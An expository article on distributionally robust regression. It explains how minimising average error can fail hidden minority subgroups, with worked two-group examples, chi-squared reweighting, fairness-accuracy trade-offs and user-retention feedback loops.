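# Distributionally robust regression with unknown subgroups: trading average error against minority-group error

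## Average error, hidden subgroups and the idea of hedging

Regression predicts a number (the outcome) from other measurements on the same case (the inputs), such as a wine's quality score from its chemistry. A regression model is a formula with adjustable coefficients. To fit it, an analyst chooses the coefficients that best predict the known outcomes of past cases, nearly always by minimizing the average error. A model can do well on average and still do badly on a small part of the population, and the data often don't record who is in that part. Distributionally robust regression instead chooses coefficients to minimize the worst average error that a limited reweighting of the data could produce. This makes predictions somewhat less accurate for the typical case but keeps the error lower for groups that the data do not label.

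### Average loss and what it hides

Let $x$ stand for the inputs, $y$ for the outcome and $\theta$ for the coefficients. A loss $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ scores a single prediction, and for a linear model the usual choice is squared error, $(y-\theta^\top x)^2$. The quantity an analyst would like to keep low is the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$, the average over the whole population $P$. Nobody has the whole population, so the standard method minimises the average over the $n$ cases in hand:

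$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Statisticians call expected loss "risk", hence the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With squared error, ERM is ordinary least squares.

Each case has weight $1/n$, so a subgroup with one case in ten supplies one term in ten of the sum. This matters when the inputs relate to the outcome differently in that subgroup. Such a subgroup is latent if there is no record of who belongs to it. Duchi and Namkoong (2021), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simulate a simple example with two independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ for 90% of cases and $x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$ for the other 10%. In both groups, the outcome also includes noise with variance 0.01. A single linear model must predict the outcome for both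 groups.

With plenty of data, least squares gives $x_2$ the coefficient 0.91, the average of 1 and 0.1 weighted by group size. The majority's expected squared error is then $0.09^2 + 0.01$, about 0.018, and the minority's is $0.81^2 + 0.01$, about 0.67, which is about 37 times as large. The overall average is 0.083, which looks fine. A coefficient of 0.55, halfway between the groups, would give both groups an error of about 0.21. This would cut the minority's error by about two thirds but make the overall average about two and a half times as large.

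Deployed systems show the same pattern. Speech recognisers with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on minority accents. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) list similar findings for face recognition, language identification and video captioning in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They call low average loss combined with high minority loss "representation disparity", and attribute it to optimising the average.

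### Why nobody knows who is in the subgroup

If the data recorded group membership, the analyst could at least compute each group's error separately, but sometimes the law forbids collecting it. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, guidance from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions such as self-tests and monitoring that a court or an enforcement agency requires. The restriction was originally meant to prevent deliberate discrimination (*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, 2026), but it also denies well-meaning lenders the information they would need to check a model.

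In other settings, privacy makes group data unavailable. Government agencies may hold the data but be unable to share it with each other. People may reasonably prefer not to disclose their sexual orientation, and if disclosure is optional, those who answer are not a random sample. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that audit their models for fairness lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent. Data can also be missing more often for one group than another.

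Hashimoto and colleagues point out that it is often unclear in advance which groups need protection. Even when sex, race and income are all recorded, the badly served group may be some combination of them. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that defining such combinations by hand requires arbitrary cut-offs and produces many tiny groups. Partial lists are also risky, because a fitting method that protects the listed groups has no direct control over a group missing from the list. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that such a method can leave the missing group no better off than ERM would, or worse off.

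### A population as a mixture

The standard way to write all this down treats the population as a mixture of $K$ groups,

$$P = \alpha_1 P_1 + \alpha_2 P_2 + \dots + \alpha_K P_K$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of inputs and outcomes within group $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the group's share. In the setting of Hashimoto and colleagues, the analyst knows neither the shares nor the group distributions nor even $K$. Each group has its own expected loss,

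$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(\theta;x,y)], \qquad R_{\max}(\theta) = \max_k R_k(\theta)$$

For the rare group, $R_k$ is the minority loss. $R_{\max}$ is the worst-group loss, and the minimax estimator is the model that minimizes it. In the simulation above, that model has a coefficient of 0.55.

Worst-group loss is one of several notions of fairness. Hashimoto and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare, and treat predictive accuracy as the good to be distributed. Unlike demographic parity, worst-group loss does not require predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. Liu and colleagues stress that a model can have a low worst-group loss and still violate parity criteria.

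The largest group loss also matters for reasons other than fairness, because the group shares in the training data may differ from those in use. If group $k$ makes up a fraction $\beta_k$ of future cases, the expected loss becomes $\beta_1 R_1 + \dots + \beta_K R_K$. This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them, whatever the new shares are. A low average loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a low loss when the shares change. In the simulation, least squares has a lower expected loss than the compromise model as long as the minority makes up less than 30% of cases. At 50%, the error of least squares is 0.34, while that of the compromise model is still 0.21.

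Subgroup shares can change because a lender expands into a new region, because years pass, or because of the model itself. Hashimoto and colleagues analyse a service that loses users when it serves them badly and refits its model on those who remain. In their simplest case, half the users have the outcome $-1$ and half have $+1$, and the service predicts one number for everybody under squared error. Predicting zero treats the two groups alike. But if the fraction of users who stay falls exponentially with their loss, any small imbalance in numbers grows, because the average moves towards the larger group, the smaller group's loss rises and more of its members leave. The only other fixed points are the means of the two groups. Repeated ERM alone can therefore make an initially even-handed model favour one group.

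### Hedging against reweighted data

Without membership labels nobody can measure the worst-group loss, let alone minimise it. The way round this starts from the observation that a subgroup is a reweighted version of the whole. Take the population, give more weight to the group's members and less to everyone else, and in the limit the group alone remains. So if a model has a low expected loss under every reweighting up to a certain size, it has a low expected loss on the subgroup, whoever its members are. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for such a model:

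$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{Q \,:\, D_f(Q\|P)\,\le\,\rho} \;\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$$

The goal is to choose the model that minimizes the largest expected loss over all distributions $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of $P$. These distributions form the uncertainty set, also called the ambiguity set, and $\rho$ is its radius.

The distance $D_f$ is an f-divergence, which depends only on the ratio $dQ/dP$ between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to the same case. To compute it, we apply a function $f$ to each case's ratio and average the results over $P$. The function $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$, so cases whose probability stays the same add nothing to the divergence. The chi-squared divergence uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ and the Kullback-Leibler divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$.

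In practice, the empirical distribution of the $n$ observed cases replaces $P$, and $Q$ assigns those cases non-negative weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that sum to one. The chi-squared distance is then $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (nq_i-1)^2$. When $\rho=0$, the only allowed weights are $q_i=1/n$, and the robust problem reduces to ERM. A larger $\rho$ allows more uneven weights, and for any given model the worst-case weights put more weight on the cases with large losses.

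Some numbers give a feel for the scale. Suppose the subgroup makes up 10% of the data. Weights that double its share to 20% lie at a chi-squared distance of 0.056. Weights that leave nobody but the subgroup lie at 4.5. (Hashimoto and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which doubles both figures, so radii from different papers are not directly comparable.)

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* points out that fairness problems are largely intractable without either demographic information or assumptions. DRO relies on an assumption about subgroup size. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, state this assumption explicitly by setting a lower bound on the subgroup's share of the population and protecting every subgroup at least that large. When DRO uses a radius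 instead, the assumption is implicit, and a group too small for the radius may get little help.

The uncertainty set also contains many reweightings that match no real subgroup, and training has to hedge against those too. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their formulation is more conservative than methods in which the groups are known. They add that it does not guarantee a better result than ERM when the actual shift is not the worst case, so whether hedging helps is partly an empirical question.

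One could instead try to find the groups, as mixture models do. Liu and colleagues offer a recent version for regression. Their linear method alternates between estimating the probability that each case belongs to each of $G$ groups and refitting one regression per group, then combines the regressions with weights chosen for the worst case. It needs attributes that carry information about group membership and a choice of $G$, and, as with other mixture fits, its solution can depend on the starting point. DRO needs neither the attributes nor a choice of $G$. Its optimization problem is also convex whenever the loss is convex in $\theta$, as squared error is for a linear model, because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, so a poor starting point does not lead to a worse solution. Unlike a mixture model, however, DRO does not describe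 who the groups are.

### Where the idea comes from

Hedging against a set of distributions is older than its use on subgroups. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the idea is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Control engineers later designed controllers for the worst dynamics within a Kullback-Leibler ball, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used a similar approach to study decision-makers who distrust their own model of the economy. In operations research, Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors introduced in 2013 the kind of set that DRO for subgroups uses, a neighbourhood of the observed data with an adjustable radius.

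Much of the operations research that followed still focused on average loss. It shrinks the radius of the uncertainty set in proportion to $1/n$ and uses the worst case within that set as a confidence bound on the expected loss under $P$. Duchi and Namkoong, in a 2018 preprint that became an *Annals of Statistics* article in 2021, hold the radius fixed as the data grow. They do so because the model may face a population that differs from the one that produced the data, and more data from the old population does not remove that difference. They worked out the statistical theory for this case, including how much data it requires, and showed in stylised regression problems that the robust model moves towards the minimax estimator without group labels.

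### Reweighting points or moving them

An f-divergence is one way to measure the distance between distributions, and the main alternative in this literature is the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn and colleagues explain it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where moving sand farther takes more work. A Wasserstein ball around the data contains distributions whose points have shifted a little, such as a set of loan files in which every income is slightly off. The distributions in a chi-squared or Kullback-Leibler ball keep each data point where it is and change only its weight.

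Chi-squared and Wasserstein balls guard against different things. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) separates data corruption, where the points themselves change through measurement error, rounding or tampering, from subpopulation shift, where the same points occur with new frequencies. A neglected subgroup is a case of subpopulation shift, because its members' records are accurate and already in the data but too few. The chi-squared ball suits this case because the distance to a subgroup has a ceiling that depends only on the subgroup's share of the population. A group with a tenth of the population is at most 4.5 away, however unusual its inputs or outcomes. A Wasserstein ball would have to be large enough to reach the subgroup from the bulk of the data, and a ball that large would also let the majority's records move just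 as far, to values that resemble no real person's. Reweighting also has a computational advantage, since Duchi and Namkoong report that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions.

A chi-squared or Kullback-Leibler ball excludes every distribution that puts any weight outside the observed points. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) presents this as a serious defect, and the argument for Wasserstein balls starts from it. For subgroups, the defect matters only for people with no counterparts in the training data, because reweighting cannot protect them. Robustness to one kind of shift also does not guarantee robustness to another. Blanchet and colleagues cite studies in which models that withstood subpopulation shifts still failed on corrupted data.

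## When least squares fails a rare subgroup, and when it does not

Hedging against unknown subgroups is worth the loss in average accuracy only if ordinary least squares predicts poorly for some group, and often it doesn't. A two-group example that can be solved by hand shows how large a rare group's error can be, how much average accuracy we must give up to reduce it, and what must be true of the data for least squares to predict poorly for any group.

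### Two groups, one set of coefficients

Let the inputs $x$ be independent standard normal variables in both groups. In group $g$ the outcome is $y=\theta_g^\top x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The minority's share of the population is $p=0.1$, and $D=\|\theta_{\text{min}}-\theta_{\text{maj}}\|$ is the distance between the two coefficient vectors. The simulation in the previous section is the case $D=0.9$, $\sigma^2=0.01$.

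With inputs like these, a model with coefficients $\theta$ has expected squared error $\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_g\|^2$ in group $g$. The first term is noise that no model can predict. The second is the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the ones the group needs. Only models on the straight line segment between $\theta_{\text{maj}}$ and $\theta_{\text{min}}$ are worth considering, because any other model is farther from both groups than some point on the segment. A single number therefore describes the fit: the fraction $t$ of the way it lies from the majority's coefficients to the minority's. The two group losses are

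$$R_{\text{maj}}(t)=\sigma^2+t^2D^2,\qquad R_{\text{min}}(t)=\sigma^2+(1-t)^2D^2$$

Weighting them by group size and completing the square gives the average loss:

$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{maj}}(t)+p\,R_{\text{min}}(t)=\sigma^2+p(1-p)D^2+(t-p)^2D^2$$

Only the last term depends on $t$, and it is zero at $t=p$. When the minority is one tenth of the population, ERM therefore moves one tenth of the way towards it. The loss above the noise is then $0.81D^2$ for the minority, $0.01D^2$ for the majority and $0.09D^2$ on average. The minimax estimator equalises the two group losses at $t=0.5$, where both are $0.25D^2$. The table gives the losses above the noise for values of $t$ in between, in units of $D^2$.

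| Fit ($t$) | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising $t$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minority's loss by $0.17D^2$ and raises the average loss by only $0.01D^2$, a ratio of seventeen to one. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 gives a ratio of about one and a half to one. The first step has the better ratio because the extra average loss, $(t-p)^2D^2$, is tiny near ERM, whereas the minority's loss starts falling immediately.

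This is not a quirk of the numbers. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups that must share one linear model, and prove a general version. Near the model that minimises a weighted average of the group losses, a small change in the coefficients raises that average only in proportion to the square of the change, while each group's own loss generally moves in direct proportion to it. In the example, a step of size $s$ away from ERM changes the majority's loss by $(2ps+s^2)D^2$ and the minority's by $(-2(1-p)s+s^2)D^2$. Weighted by group size, the terms in $s$ cancel and only $s^2D^2$ remains. (The same fact makes sampling error treacherous, because an estimate slightly off target can hurt one group noticeably while the average hardly registers it.)

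### The shape of the frontier

On a graph with the minority's loss on the horizontal axis and the average loss on the vertical, ERM is the lowest point of the curve, far to the right, where the curve is flat. As the minority's loss falls, the average loss rises slowly and then more and more steeply. At the minimax point, it rises at a rate of 0.8 units per unit of minority loss removed. The curve continues to the minority's own coefficients at $t=1$, where the average loss is $0.90D^2$. But past $t=0.5$ the majority is the worse-off group, so moving further along the curve increases the worst-group loss.

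Economists study a similar curve whose axes are the two groups' errors. *Algorithm Design* (2021) introduced it as the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models for which no alternative lowers one group's error, or the gap between the groups, without raising the other group's error or widening the gap. Fallah and colleagues show that when the groups have equal noise, this frontier runs from one group's best model to the other's and is strictly convex whenever the groups need different coefficients. ERM and the minimax estimator are both on the frontier, so neither dominates the other. More data would not settle which is better, because that depends on how much an error in one group should count relative to an error in the other.

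In the example, the fit at $t$ minimises $(1-t)R_{\text{maj}}+tR_{\text{min}}$, so choosing a point on the curve amounts to choosing the minority's weight in the objective. Fallah and colleagues discuss a population split 90 to 10, where weighting by population share is the natural starting point but a planner might prefer to weight the groups equally. Equal weighting, which practitioners call weighting by inverse class frequency, moves the fit here from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.5$ and makes each minority case count nine times as much as a majority case. Setting these weights directly requires group labels, so an analyst without labels has to get the weights another way.

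### What the failure requires

ERM and the minimax fit are the same if $D$ is zero, so the minimax fit helps the minority only when the groups need different coefficients, and it helps noticeably only when that difference is large enough relative to the noise. If $D^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, moving from ERM to the minimax fit cuts the minority's total loss from $1.81\sigma^2$ to $1.25\sigma^2$. If $D^2$ is a tenth of $\sigma^2$, the same move cuts it only from $1.081\sigma^2$ to $1.025\sigma^2$, a much smaller gain.

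Groups can need different coefficients for ordinary reasons, such as measurement error. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved borrowers. When an input measures the same underlying quantity with more error in one group, the best predictor for that group gives the input a smaller coefficient, even if the quantity is related to the outcome in the same way in every group.

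A difference in coefficients still does no harm if each group can have its own model, but often that isn't possible, sometimes for legal reasons. According to Fallah and colleagues, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as ruling out different models for different groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models in hiring. When group membership is latent, separate models are impossible unless the inputs reveal the group.

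In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, there are five inputs, and the slope on the first is steeper by one whenever that input exceeds 1.645, which happens in 5% of cases. A linear model has to compromise between the two slopes. Adding a kink at 1.645 lets the model fit both, and for an analyst who is free to add it, this works better than any reweighting of the data.

No such remedy exists in the two-group example, because membership there is unrelated to the inputs and two people with identical records can need different predictions. Under squared error, the best prediction from the inputs alone is the average outcome of people with those inputs, $(0.9\,\theta_{\text{maj}}+0.1\,\theta_{\text{min}})^\top x$, which is the ERM line. A neural network with unlimited data would learn the same line and leave the minority with the same $0.81D^2$. Only a new input that carries information about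 the group, or a different objective, changes the result.

The rarer the minority, the more ERM's compromise favors the majority. ERM leaves a minority of share $p$ with an error of $(1-p)^2D^2$ above the noise. With equal groups that is $0.25D^2$, and ERM is already minimax. At a share of 30% it is $0.49D^2$, and moving to the minimax fit roughly halves this while raising the average only from $0.21D^2$ to $0.25D^2$. At a share of 1% the minority's error is $0.98D^2$, and the minimax fit raises the average from about $0.01D^2$ to $0.25D^2$, roughly twenty-five times as much. Full minimax protection therefore raises the average more when the minority is rarer. A small step away from ERM raises the average only slightly at any share. Increasing $t$ by 0.1 from the ERM fit always adds $0.01D^2$ to the average, and for the 1% group it reduces the error by $0.19D^2$.

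Even full protection, a fit halfway between the two coefficient vectors, removes at most three quarters of the rare group's loss above noise, however rare the group is. A loss of $0.25D^2$ always remains, so one linear model cannot serve both groups well when their coefficients are far apart.

A rare group is also not always the worst-off one. Suppose the groups differ in noise as well as in coefficients. As long as the result lies between 0 and 1, the minimax fit is at

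$$t=\tfrac12+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{min}}-\sigma^2_{\text{maj}}}{2D^2}$$

If the majority's noise variance exceeds the minority's by exactly $0.8D^2$, then $t=0.1$ and ERM needs no correction. If the gap is larger, the majority has the higher loss under ERM, and lowering the worst-group loss means making predictions less accurate for the minority.

In the opposite case, the fit with the lowest worst-group loss does not give the two groups equal losses. Let the minority's noise variance be $2D^2$ higher than the majority's. At the minority's own coefficients, $t=1$, the minority's loss still exceeds the majority's by $D^2$. The only way to close the gap is to push the fit past those coefficients to $t=1.5$, where the losses are equal but both are higher than at $t=1$. *Algorithm Design* treats situations of this kind as a strong conflict between fairness and accuracy, because narrowing the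 gap makes both groups worse off. The minimax estimator stops at $t=1$, although equal losses would require $t=1.5$.

### When one coefficient vector is right for everyone

In some populations robust and ordinary regression have the same solution, whatever the radius. Duchi and Namkoong prove this for two kinds of data.

The first result assumes that $y=\theta_*^\top x+\varepsilon$ holds for the whole population with a single $\theta_*$, and that at every value of the inputs the noise has a symmetric distribution with one peak, at zero. A model with other coefficients $\theta$ has error $\varepsilon-(\theta-\theta_*)^\top x$, which is the same noise shifted off centre. Anderson's theorem implies that an interval centred on zero captures the most probability when the noise is also centred on zero. The shifted error is therefore at least as likely as the unshifted one to exceed any given threshold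 in absolute value, so the true coefficients minimise the probability of a loss above any given level.

That is a much stronger property than having the lowest average loss, and it implies that $\theta_*$ also minimises the DRO objective at every radius. This is because the worst-case average loss over an f-divergence ball depends only on the distribution of the losses, and it cannot fall when losses become larger in this sense.

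If the same coefficients hold for every group, least squares can suit them all even when their noise levels and input distributions differ. A group may be much older or poorer than average without being poorly served. A subgroup may also be much harder to predict than the rest, and so have a far higher loss, even though no other coefficients would predict it better. High loss in a subgroup is therefore weak evidence that least squares has failed it, because the loss may be all noise. In the simulation from the previous section, however, noise accounts for only 0.01 of the minority's loss of 0.67.

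The other result covers inputs and outcome that are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The prediction error is then normal with mean zero for any choice of coefficients, so the coefficients affect only its variance. Least squares minimises that variance, and a normal error with smaller variance is less likely to exceed any threshold in size, so the robust solution is again the least squares solution. This holds even if the analyst omits relevant inputs, provided all the variables are jointly Gaussian, because the omitted ones then act like extra Gaussian noise.

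The two-group example falls outside both results. At a value of $x$ where the two groups' expected outcomes are far apart, nine tenths of the outcomes cluster around one value and one tenth around another, so the distribution is neither symmetric nor, if the gap is large enough, single-peaked. A few large errors all fall on the same side, and a different fit can shrink them. Skewed noise can have the same effect even without subgroups, so the symmetry assumption matters.

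Duchi and Namkoong call the existence of such a uniformly best model a strong condition. Their equivalence is also a population result. With a finite sample, the robust estimate may be less precise than ordinary least squares even when such a model exists.

### How the spread of the inputs changes each group's pull

The tidy result that ERM moves a fraction $p$ of the way towards the minority relies on both groups having the same spread of inputs. In general, least squares weights each group by its size and by how much its inputs vary. With $\Sigma_g=\mathbb{E}_g[xx^\top]$, which is the covariance matrix when the inputs have mean zero, the pooled coefficients are

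$$\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\big((1-p)\Sigma_{\text{maj}}+p\,\Sigma_{\text{min}}\big)^{-1}\big((1-p)\Sigma_{\text{maj}}\theta_{\text{maj}}+p\,\Sigma_{\text{min}}\theta_{\text{min}}\big)$$

Fallah and colleagues derive this formula for arbitrary group weights. They explain that a given error in a coefficient increases squared error more where the input varies more, so least squares puts more weight on avoiding that error there. Duchi and Namkoong give the plain average of the group coefficients as the least-squares solution for a mixture of linear groups, but in general that holds only when the groups' inputs have the same covariance.

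The effect appears even with a single input. Let its variance be 1 in the majority and $v$ in the minority, which is still 10% of the population. Losses again exclude noise and are in units of $D^2$.

| Minority input variance ($v$) | ERM fit ($t$) | Minority loss under ERM | Minimax fit ($t$) | Loss of both groups at minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
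| 4 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A minority with widely spread inputs pulls the fit much closer to its own coefficients. At $v=9$ it pulls as hard as a majority nine times its size, so the fit lies halfway between the two groups' coefficients. The minority's loss is still higher than in the equal-spread case, because the remaining error in the coefficient multiplies larger inputs. Its loss above noise is nine times the majority's.

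A minority group whose inputs barely vary has almost no influence on the coefficient, but a wrong slope causes only limited error for the group because its inputs are so narrowly spread. If those inputs later spread out until they vary as much as the majority's and nobody refits the model, the group's loss rises from $0.24D^2$ to about $0.95D^2$.

The same weighting appears in econometric studies of treatment effects. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) considers a regression with control variables in which the effect of an input differs from case to case. The estimated coefficient is a weighted average of those effects, with more weight on cases where the input varies more given the controls. Least squares recovers this average without estimating the separate effects. The average is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show whether the effects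 differ, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a hidden subgroup.

When a regression has several inputs, a group can strongly affect one coefficient and barely affect another. For instance, a group whose members all have similar incomes contributes little to the coefficient on income, whatever its size. An analyst therefore cannot judge a group's influence on the fit from its size alone.

### When badly served users leave

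So far the minority's share has been fixed. In the service that Hashimoto and colleagues analyse, which loses the users it serves badly, the share changes from round to round. Let the retention function $\nu$, which falls as loss rises, give the fraction who stay. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round and $b_k$ newcomers arrive in each round, the next round has

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k(\theta))+b_k$$

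The service then refits by ERM on the new mix. Suppose there are $K$ groups with equal numbers and equal losses $R$, and that these numbers reproduce themselves from round to round. This balanced state looks fair, but it lasts only if small disturbances die out. For strongly convex losses such as squared error, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that they grow whenever

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^\top\big)>\frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}$$

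Each row of $\nabla L$ is the gradient of one group's loss with respect to the coefficients, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how much a small change in the user mix shifts the group losses once the service has refitted. The right side, which measures resistance to such a change, is large when many users leave each round anyway, because newcomers arrive in fixed numbers and then make up much of the population. It is small when retention drops sharply with loss.

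For two equal groups in the running example, the left side is $D^2$. With exponential retention, $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$, the right side is $2(e^R-1)$, where $R=\sigma^2+D^2/4$ is the loss at the halfway fit. The case from the previous section, with outcomes of $-1$ and $+1$ and no noise, has $D=2$. The left side is then 4 and the right side about 3.4, so the balance is slightly unstable. Adding noise with variance 0.2 raises the right side to about 4.6, which makes the balance stable. The balance is also stable with no noise and a larger disagreement of $D^2=8$, where the right side is about 12.8. Worse predictions can stabilize the balance under this retention function because they drive so many people out of both groups that newcomers reset the mix in every round. The loop causes harm when users stay long enough for small differences in loss to add up.

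Even that protection disappears if the service minimises average absolute error instead. The best single prediction for outcomes of $-1$ and $+1$ is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can make the balanced state stable in this case.

The loop also widens the gap when one group is a minority from the start. Take the running example with $D^2=1$, noise variance 0.1 and exponential retention, and let 1,000 newcomers arrive per round, 100 of them from the minority. Under repeated ERM, the service settles at about 9,430 majority users and 150 minority users. The minority's share falls from 10% to 1.6%, and its loss above noise rises from 0.81 to 0.97. A service that always uses the halfway fit keeps the minority at 10%, with about 340 minority users, but it has only about 3,050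 majority users because it predicts much worse for them. Compared with ERM, the halfway fit more than doubles the number of minority users but shrinks the whole service by almost two thirds. The service would shrink less with a gentler retention function, but the example shows why a company that counts total users may be content with ERM.

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the loop in a simulated classification task. They placed two groups so that one boundary classifies both accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. The groups started at the same size, and users left each group in proportion to its error rate. Logistic regression fitted by ERM began with similar, high accuracy for both groups. Random fluctuations then gave one group an advantage, and on most runs the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With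 DRO it stayed near 80%. In a separate check, DRO correctly classified 75% of a minority group that made up only 1% of the data.

In their other experiment, the researchers trained text autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, each retyped ten tweets with the help of one of the systems, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. Half of the 1,000 assignments used tweets in African-American English and half in Standard American English. The researchers used the answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the training mix, then simulated what would happen over many rounds. DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with only a slight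 drop for Standard American English.

These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect. The workers typed assigned tweets and did not necessarily speak the dialect. They also reported only whether they would keep using the system, and might have acted differently in practice. The researchers did not observe the feedback itself because a live experiment would have been too expensive. Unexpectedly, the minority's satisfaction and retention were higher than the majority's under DRO, apparently because workers valued help with slang more than help with common words. The loss that the models minimised was therefore an imperfect measure of what users cared about.

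*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models the loop in a recommender system with popular-taste and niche-taste users. A linear classifier trained with squared error guesses each visitor's taste. A correct guess makes users of that type more likely to return, and a wrong one makes them less likely to. The two types never both disappear. But if their average features point in broadly similar directions, niche users start to leave once the popular type's share exceeds a threshold. In the baseline simulation that threshold is 35%, so the niche users disappear even from an even split. The popular type's features are larger in that simulation, which gives it more influence on the shared classifier than its share of users alone would, much as in the example with unequal input spread. If the average features point in sufficiently different directions, one classifier can serve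 both types, so the service keeps both whatever their shares.

The threshold also changes as users come and go. In one run by Shashidhar and colleagues, the popular share was 50% and the threshold started at 53%, so visits from both types of user were rising. The threshold then fell to 49% and the niche users began to leave, a problem that a service would have missed if it had checked only the early rounds.

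How fast the loop runs depends on who replaces the people who leave. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the constant inflow $b_k$ works against the drift. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop without this constant inflow, in which a newcomer immediately replaces each departing user and the current population influences who joins. A population that starts balanced ends up with too many users from the group that was initially more interested in the platform's content.

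Direct evidence from deployed services is thin. Shashidhar and colleagues analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. Nearly half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with about a quarter of those with mostly popular tastes. Users who left had also tended to click on items further down the recommendation list, perhaps because the top of the list did not suit them. We cannot tell from the logs whether poor recommendations caused the departures, since niche listeners may also leave because the catalogue lacks their music or because a rival service specialises in it. When the researchers fitted their model to the platform's data, the conditions for losing the niche group were met, and the simulated service lost that group.

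## How the robust estimator reweights the data

DRO needs no group labels because it computes its weights from the losses. For any candidate coefficients, it finds the weights within the radius that give the highest loss, then adjusts the coefficients to lower the loss under those weights.

### The worst case as a choice of likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio $L=dQ/dP$ is the factor by which a reweighted distribution $Q$ multiplies the probability of each case. A ratio of 2 doubles a case's weight and a ratio of 0 removes the case. With $n$ observed cases, $L_i=nq_i$. In these terms the worst-case expected loss is

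$$\mathcal{R}_f(\theta;P)=\sup_{L\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell(\theta;x,y)]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_P[L]=1,\;\;\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]\le\rho\Big\}$$

The first constraint keeps the total probability at one. The second limits how uneven the ratios can be. Duchi and Namkoong work mostly with the Cressie-Read family of divergences, which has a single parameter, the power $k$:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$$

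Setting $k=2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and the limit as $k$ approaches 1 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the ratio $t$ is large, $f_k(t)$ grows like $t^k$, so a larger $k$ more strongly penalizes putting very heavy weight on a few cases.

### Ten losses by hand

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on nine cases and 11 on the tenth. The mean loss is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. With the chi-squared divergence and $\rho=0.02$, the worst-case weights raise the hard case's probability from 0.10 to 0.16 and lower each of the others from 0.10 to about 0.093. These weights use up the whole radius:

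$$\tfrac{1}{20}\big[(1.6-1)^2+9\,(0.933-1)^2\big]=\tfrac{1}{20}(0.36+0.04)=0.02$$

The worst-case mean is $0.16\times 11+0.84\times 1=2.6$.

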